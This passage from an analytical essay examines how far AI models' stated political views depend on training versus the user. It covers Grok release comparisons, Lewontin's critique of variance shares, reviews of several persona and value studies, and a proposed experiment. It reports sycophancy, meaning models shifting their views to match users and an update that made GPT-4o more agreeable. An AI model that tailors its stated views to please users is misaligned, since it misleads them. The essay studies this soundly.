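A more conservative default can't explain all of this, because it would have lowered every average, and the average for moderate conservatives rose by 1.7 points. The gap between the averages for strong liberals and moderate conservatives shrank from 7.3 points to 0.8, which suggests that users in that range had less influence on Grok 4.3's position than on Grok 3's. However, all these averages leave out refusals, and a change in when Grok refused to answer could produce some of the same pattern. The samples are also small, with two answers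 behind Grok 3's average for strong conservatives and ten behind Grok 4.3's for undecided users. The February conversations weren't preregistered, and they included no users who had revealed nothing, so Grok 3 has no baseline.

Scoring every refusal as a moderate answer, a 5, would have hidden almost all of the change, because the two releases would then average 5.10 and 4.72.

Nobody outside xAI knows for certain what changed between them. Since Timoneda used the programming interface rather than the consumer app, new weights seem the more likely explanation, but the company could also have added hidden instructions or a filter on the replies. It is also unclear whether xAI intended the result. The company has presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considers too progressive, and the new pattern fits that aim, but it could also be a side effect of unrelated training decisions.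 Researchers can't check because Grok 3 is no longer available.

Whichever it was, the company changed how much a strong liberal's opinion affected Grok's answer. The scripted users were identical in February and July, but the same seven messages from a strong liberal got a pro-choice answer from one release and a fairly neutral or mildly restrictive one from the next, if Grok answered at all.

### What the user still contributes

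Someone could accept all this and still argue that the user determines the view, because training only makes the model defer, and the user decides what it defers to. The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe has no political content. A developer who trains a model to agree with everyone no longer decides what it says about rent control.

If a model defers almost completely to the user, its stated views seem to depend more on the user than on its training. With *b* = 0 and *w* = 5, the model supports the claim 99 percent of the time for a supporter and 1 percent of the time for an opponent. We could predict its next answer almost entirely from the user's opinion, whereas knowing how the developer trained it would only tell us that its answers depend on that opinion.

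The argument that a model's stated views depend mainly on the user gets weaker as the model's default view gets stronger or its deference more selective. Grok 4.3 moved only a little towards the views of strong liberals but a good deal towards those of strong conservatives, so its makers had determined, deliberately or not, which users' opinions would affect its answers. GPT-5.5 moved towards strong conservatives' views on abortion, but on average only as far as the middle of the scale, and those users did not control how far it moved.

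Even when a model takes the user's side, the user usually determines little beyond the direction of its view. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Claude stayed close to neutral through a strongly conservative user's first three statements, then leaned towards restriction in its replies to the final one, with an average of 2.97. Every one of those final replies also included the model's own argument for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy.

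Training and user influence are also less separate than the argument assumes, because training may partly reflect what earlier users and raters liked to hear. The thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update came from ChatGPT users, and if OpenAI's assessment is right, their approval helped make the model more agreeable to everyone, though none of them had asked for that and no single user could have caused it. Paid raters also influence the answers other people get, and they often judge answers to questions they didn't ask.

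## Why the user's share is hard to measure

In several experiments on stated views, researchers assign each factor a percentage of the variance in a set of answers, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. A factor's share is the part of the variance that goes along with differences in that factor. The user's share depends on which models and users the researchers included, as well as on how strongly users affect a model.

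### The same users with different percentages

Two hypothetical models answer a question about rent control on a scale where 0 is neutral. When the user gives no sign of a view, one model answers -2 and the other +2. An opponent of rent control lowers either model's answer by 1 and a supporter raises it by 1, so the four possible conversations give -3, -1, +1 and +3. These answers have a mean of 0 and a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Averaging over users gives -2 and +2 for the two models, with a variance of 4. Averaging over models gives -1 and +1 for the two users, with a variance of 1. The model therefore accounts for 80 percent of the variance and the user for 20 percent.

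If the models' own positions are instead -0.5 and +0.5, the answers are -1.5, -0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, and the variance is only 1.25. The model now accounts for 20 percent of the variance and the user for 80 percent, although each user still moves the answer by exactly 1 point. In a study of one model, training accounts for 0 percent because it is the same for every answer.

These examples have no interaction, since both models respond to users in the same way. There would be interaction if one model mirrored its users, answering -2 to the opponent and +2 to the supporter, while the other always answered 0. Both models average 0, so the model's share is 0 percent. The users' averages are -1 and +1, so the user accounts for 1 out of a total variance of 2, or 50 percent. The other 50 percent is interaction. Someone who looked only at the model's own share would conclude that the choice of model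 is irrelevant, even though it determines whether the user affects the answers.

The mix of users also affects the result. If nine in ten users are supporters, the mirroring model's average rises to 1.6 while the other model's stays at 0. The model's share then goes from 0 to 47 percent, even though neither model has changed.

| Models | Supporters among the users | Model's share | User's share | Interaction |
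|---|---|---|---|---|
| At -2 and +2 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| At -0.5 and +0.5 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| One model only | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One mirrors the user, one always answers 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| One mirrors the user, one always answers 0 | 90% | 47% | 26% | 26% |

### Lewontin's objection

Geneticists argued about the same problem half a century ago. Some researchers divided the variance in a human trait such as IQ between genes and environment to estimate how much of the trait came from each. Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, objected that this method doesn't analyse causes at all.

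Lewontin illustrates the point with a wall. If two men lay the bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. A model's answer is like the second wall, because producing it takes both trained weights and a prompt. We can't sensibly say what percentage of a single answer about rent control came from the user.

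Dividing the variance avoids this problem by measuring what contributes to differences between answers instead. Lewontin calls the result a "local analysis" because it holds only for the particular mix of genotypes and environments in the population. The share attributed to environments depends on which genotypes are common, and vice versa. He concludes that the separation of causes is an illusion.

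Removing a source of variation can therefore increase the total variation. In the example with the mirroring model, the variance is 2 when each model handles half the conversations. If everyone switched to the mirroring model, there would be no differences between models, but the variance would double to 4.

Variance shares are also a poor guide to what an intervention would do. Lewontin points out that a trait can be 100 percent heritable in a population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why some inherited disorders of metabolism can be cured. Similarly, a study might attribute all the variation in stated views to the choice of model, but an operator could make those views depend on the user with a system prompt telling every model to match the user's politics.

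Lewontin allows one exception, for causes whose effects add up. The first two rows of the table meet this condition. Either row shows that a supporter adds 1 point, and this finding would hold for any other mix of users and any other model that responds in the same way. But the user's share still changed from 20 to 80 percent. Additive effects keep their size in other settings but not their percentage share, so the size is more useful to publish.

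Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, considered several of Lewontin's observations correct and still under-appreciated thirty years later. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, was more critical of Lewontin's examples, arguing that they blur the difference between effects and measurable factors and so hide how hard it is to get from one to the other. A farmer may see that one variety of wheat grows taller than another without knowing which genes are responsible. Likewise, a large share for "model" shows that the models in a sample answer differently, but not whether the cause is the pretraining text, the raters or the company's written rules.

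### What the published shares measured

*Stable Personas* and *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* ranked models and personas in opposite orders. Two more studies add to the variation in results. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had language models judge how well one another's replies fitted a written set of values. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether a writer's apparent background affects how models resolve complaints about financial companies.

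| Study | What the score measured | Reported shares |
|---|---|---|
| *Stable Personas* | ADHD symptoms that a model reported while playing a character | Persona 92.3%, model 0.3% |
| Chang and colleagues | Fit with a set of values, as judged by other models | Persona 79%, model 21% |
| *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, four models | Comments received per post on a simulated social network | Model 31.7%, persona 5.6% |
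| Priest | Remedy chosen for a complaint | Writer's apparent background 1.6% of the variation within a complaint |

None of these scores measures a stated view on a political question. The personas in the first three studies are characters the model plays, and only Priest's personas describe the user.

The persona's share in *Stable Personas* was 92.3 percent largely because the researchers chose characters with very different levels of ADHD symptoms. They told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high symptoms. The average scores on a 36-point scale were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, compared with 14.7 when the models were given no character. We estimate from the published averages and standard deviations that the persona's share would have been roughly 71 percent with only the moderate and high characters, even though the models would have followed their instructions just as well.

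The model's small share also hides some differences. For the moderate character, average scores ranged from 15.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. The statistical analysis included no interaction between model and persona, so it couldn't test whether some models exaggerated certain characters and played down others. The model's share also rose from 0.3 to 2.6 percent when other language models rated the text it wrote in character. In 18-turn conversations, raters saw less and less of the high and moderate characters in what the models wrote, a change that self-reports alone would have missed because they barely moved.

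The shares in Chang and colleagues' experiment come from 25 combinations of five models and five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The two shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves nothing for noise or for interaction between model and persona. If a persona made Grok much kinder and GPT-4.1 only slightly kinder, that difference would have had to be counted in one of the two shares. Each combination also judged the others, so a persona could affect both the replies and the standard for judging them.

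*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* measured popularity in a simulated social network by counting the comments each member's posts received. Each member had a persona taken from a real AI agent's account. Posts by one model, gpt-oss-20b, received more comments than average whichever persona it had, while posts by Magistral Small received fewer. The number of comments therefore depended on how other models reacted to a post, as well as on which model wrote it.

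Its results also show how much a share can depend on one member of the sample. In simulations that mixed two models, the model's share was 10.2 percent overall, but 2.3 percent without the simulations that included GLM-4 and 25.2 percent without those that included Magistral. The share rose from 10.2 percent with two models to 15.6 percent with three and 31.7 percent with four, which suggests that the model matters more as the pool grows. Some of that increase could come from the choice of models rather than their number, because the four-model pool always contained the same four, including the most and least popular, and left out Gemma.

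The persona's 5.6 percent share in the four-model simulations is probably too high. The researchers checked it by fitting their statistical model to part of the data and predicting the rest. In that test the persona's share was -7 percent, meaning that predictions based on personas were worse than guessing the average. The model's share remained well above zero, at 32 percent.

Priest comes closest to measuring a user's influence, and its estimate is the smallest. Two language models were instructed to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, without changing the facts. A third model, Jev, then estimated how likely each version was to result in no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. The effects of the writer's apparent background that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for about 1.6 percent of the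 variation in Jev's probabilities between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from differences between the two rewriting models, the wording of particular versions, the order of the three options and random noise.

The 1.6 percent figure covers only the effect of writing style, because the calculation compares versions of the same complaint. It is not the user's whole share, since the differences between one complaint and another also come from users. When Priest changed the facts, for example by adding a documented bank error that cost the customer money, the three decision systems he tested responded 49 to 387 times more strongly than they did to style. Fu and colleagues' percentages, by contrast, are shares of a total that includes the differences between news items.

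A small share can also matter to individuals. Across the three systems, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. The average gaps between groups were no more than half a percentage point, so most of these reversals were arbitrary and did not consistently disadvantage one kind of writer. Some may have been justified by changes in the complaint itself, because two outside models flagged material changes of fact in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites they checked.

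### Noise and wording

Random variation between runs of the same conversation lowers the share due to everything else. If it adds a variance of 5 to the first example, the total doubles to 10, so the model's share falls from 80 to 40 percent and the user's from 20 to 10. Averaging ten runs of each conversation would cut the added variance to 0.5 and raise the shares to 73 and 18 percent. Two teams studying the same models and users could therefore publish different shares if one averaged more runs.

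In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, reported how large the noise is for ten survey questions about values, such as whether abortion is justifiable. They put the questions to twelve models, and for each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*_seed + *σ*_prompt) / *σ*_culture

Here *σ*_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the prompt stays the same, *σ*_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the system prompt, and *σ*_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations that could be scored, or 42 percent. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38.

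The ratio is deliberately strict, since adding the two standard deviations gives a higher figure than the usual formula for independent errors. It is also local in Lewontin's sense, because a more varied set of models would increase *σ*_culture and make every model look more reliable, even if each model's answers stayed the same.

Some of what Nguyen and Ahmad count as noise comes from choices an operator could make. Their 30 system prompts told the model to answer as a human being, in slightly different words and in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only about 0.1. In a study of operators, Mistral's shift would count as the operator's influence.

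Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about God's role because one model refused the standard question about God's importance. That version had the highest median ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they returned to the standard wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and abortion became the least reliable question. Two of the models refused some questions every time, and the researchers excluded those cases because constant refusal would have looked like perfect consistency.

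### Simulated users and model judges

Chance has more opportunities to affect the outcome of a long conversation. Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 of their five-turn conversations twice with identical settings, and the judge gave the same verdict both times in 117 (79.1 percent). The researchers suggest an error margin of about 20 percent for the verdict on a single topic.

The labels built from those verdicts are even less certain. The "sycophant" label depends on two verdicts. If each has a 79.1 percent chance of staying the same on a rerun, and the two are independent, both stay the same about 63 percent of the time. For an assistant that agreed with the claim in all three conversations, all three verdicts stay the same about 49 percent of the time, although one change would often only turn "agree" into "leaning agree".

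Which model played the user mattered less than one might expect. Nogueira and colleagues repeated 300 conversations with eight different models as the user, and any two of them led to the same verdict about 73 percent of the time, about 6 points less often than two runs with the same simulated user. All eight agreed in 45.4 percent of the conversations with a complete set of verdicts.

A harder problem is that these simulated users adapt to the assistant. An assistant that concedes early may get different arguments from one that keeps objecting, so by the fifth turn the two haven't faced the same user. Lewontin describes a similar difficulty in genetics. A heat-sensitive animal may seek out cooler places, so its genes affect its environment, and dividing the variance between genes and environment makes even less sense. Timoneda avoided this problem by fixing his users' lines in advance, but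 real people react to the replies they get.

Most of these studies also rely on language models to score the answers. Nogueira and colleagues had four models judge the same 300 conversations. Pairs of judges agreed on 78 to 90 percent of them, and all four agreed on 70.3 percent. The researchers attribute the disagreements to ambiguous conversations rather than to bias in any judge. But Grok 4.2 classified 21 percent of the conversations as neutral, while the other three did so for 10 to 13 percent. With Grok as the judge, many assistants would probably have seemed less sycophantic, and rerunning the conversations wouldn't have corrected this.

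Researchers often don't know exactly what they are testing, either. A difference between two products may come from their hidden system prompts even if a study reports it as a difference between models. *Stable Personas* ran each model with its provider's default settings for choosing among likely words, and acknowledges that its figure for the model includes the effect of those defaults. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that providers can also update a model without announcing it. If that happens during an experiment, researchers could mistake part of the effect of a change in training for an effect of whatever they were varying at the time.

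### What real conversations can and can't tell us

Researchers can avoid simulated users by studying records of ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They identified 3,307 values in the models' replies and studied how these varied with context. They counted as a value any normative consideration that a reply states or demonstrates, a much broader category than stated views. A reply about baby care, for example, can show concern for safety without taking a side on anything.

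The user's question strongly affects which values come up in the reply. Anthropic's research summary *Values in the wild* gives the examples of a parent asking for tips on looking after a new baby and a worker asking for advice about a conflict with a boss. The reply to the parent might emphasise caution or convenience, and the reply to the worker might emphasise assertiveness or harmony. Parents and workers would get replies with different values even if Claude paid no attention to who was asking.

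The same problem affects politics. Suppose a model ignores its users' politics. Its answers about the environment always score 8 on a scale where higher numbers are more progressive, and its answers about taxes always score 4. If progressives ask about the environment 80 percent of the time and taxes 20 percent of the time, and conservatives do the reverse, progressives get answers that average 7.2 and conservatives get answers that average 4.8. The 2.4-point gap comes entirely from what people chose to ask, even though it looks like sycophancy.

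Comparing users who asked about the same topic may not isolate the user's influence, because users with different politics may ask different questions about it. Immigration, for example, includes both a question about visa forms and a question about whether migrants cause crime. People also choose their assistant. If conservatives prefer a model that already agrees with them, agreement between users and models will be common in the records even if neither influenced the other.

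Anthropic has since published a follow-up on how Claude's values differ between models and languages. The Decoder reports that it covered 309,815 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May 2026. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter post about the research, reports that the sample was split evenly among three Claude models and the 20 most common languages, and included only tasks without a single right answer. The even split makes models and languages easier to compare, but it means the sample doesn't represent Claude's users as a whole.

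Anthropic reduced thousands of values to four axes, based on which ones tend to appear together. Warm replies, for instance, are often also encouraging. The Decoder says the axes capture about 15 percent of the variation that remains after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values. That figure measures how well the four axes summarise what is left after the analysis has removed most of the user's likely influence, not the model's share of the variation. If, hypothetically, the task, topic and user's values accounted for 60 percent of all the variation, the axes would capture 15 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 6 percent of the total.

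Controlling for the user's values may also remove some of Claude's influence, because what users say in a conversation may partly reflect what Claude has already told them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the sample, produced the labels, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic tested them for language bias but couldn't rule it out entirely. Differences between languages are also hard to attribute to either the user or training. Writing in Portuguese reveals something about the user, but if Claude replies differently in Portuguese, the cause could equally be the smaller amount of Portuguese text in its training.

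Records of real use are better suited to measuring how often people reveal their politics. An experiment can show that a strongly conservative user shifts a model's answers by two points, but not whether such users appear in one in five conversations or one in five hundred.

### A better experiment

Lewontin thought geneticists should stop studying variance shares and instead study the "norm of reaction", a table that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. He considered this table impossible to compile for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same human genotype in many environments, but it is possible with fruit flies. In the data he used, larvae with different chromosomes grew up at three temperatures, and the chromosome with the best survival rate at one temperature often did worse than others at another.

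Language models are easier to study than flies in this respect, because researchers can copy a model exactly and give every copy a different user. But most experiments on stated views don't vary training in a controlled way. They compare different companies' finished products, which differ in their pretraining text, size, raters and rules all at once. Atwell and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues came closer by comparing the same model before and after extra training, but each study involved only one small model or pair of models.

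A stronger design would start with one base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and train it in several ways. One version could learn from people rating the replies to their own prompts, and another from strangers rating the same replies. A third could be penalized for agreeing with the user, and a fourth could follow a written rule about how to treat a user's politics. Runs of the same method can differ by chance, so researchers would need to repeat each one, perhaps three times.

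Researchers would then test each trained model without a system prompt and with three different ones: a political persona, an instruction to personalise, and an instruction to ignore the user's politics. Some versions would also include a description of the user, worded identically but placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, to separate the effect of the description from the effect of its position.

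The users should be a representative sample of the public rather than nine political types or a set of emphatic debaters. Participants would first fill in a survey about their politics and then write to an assistant in their own words. The researchers would assign topics at random so that a participant's politics couldn't determine the subject. They would send each person's opening message to every version of the model, along with a baseline copy without any sign of the writer's views and a copy that attributed those views to a stranger.

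Four training methods, three runs of each and the four main system prompts would give 48 versions. If 500 people each wrote about three topics, and every version answered each message five times, there would be 360,000 answers to the opening messages alone. Each answer is only a single reply, though, and the researchers could reduce the number by sending each message to only some of the versions.

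Replaying someone's second message makes no sense if the first reply has changed, so for later turns the researchers would randomly assign participants to live conversations with different versions. They would then be comparing groups of people rather than replies to the same words, and they would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size. Both parts should count refusals as a separate outcome and have people score enough of the answers to check the model judges.

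The main result would be a table showing how far each kind of user moved each version, on the original scale and in log-odds. Readers could then calculate variance shares for any mix of users and models, much as we got the 47 percent above by changing the proportion of supporters. Records of real conversations could supply a realistic mix.

All the versions would share their pretraining, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect without a second base model. The researchers would choose the training methods, and a company's actual methods might produce larger or smaller differences. Researchers outside the AI companies would probably have to use open models, which are often smaller than the ones most people talk to. "Driven more by the user" would also still have three meanings. The table could show directly whether the claim is true in the first sense, but it could do so in the second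 sense only for a stated mix, and in the third only for the training methods the researchers had tried.
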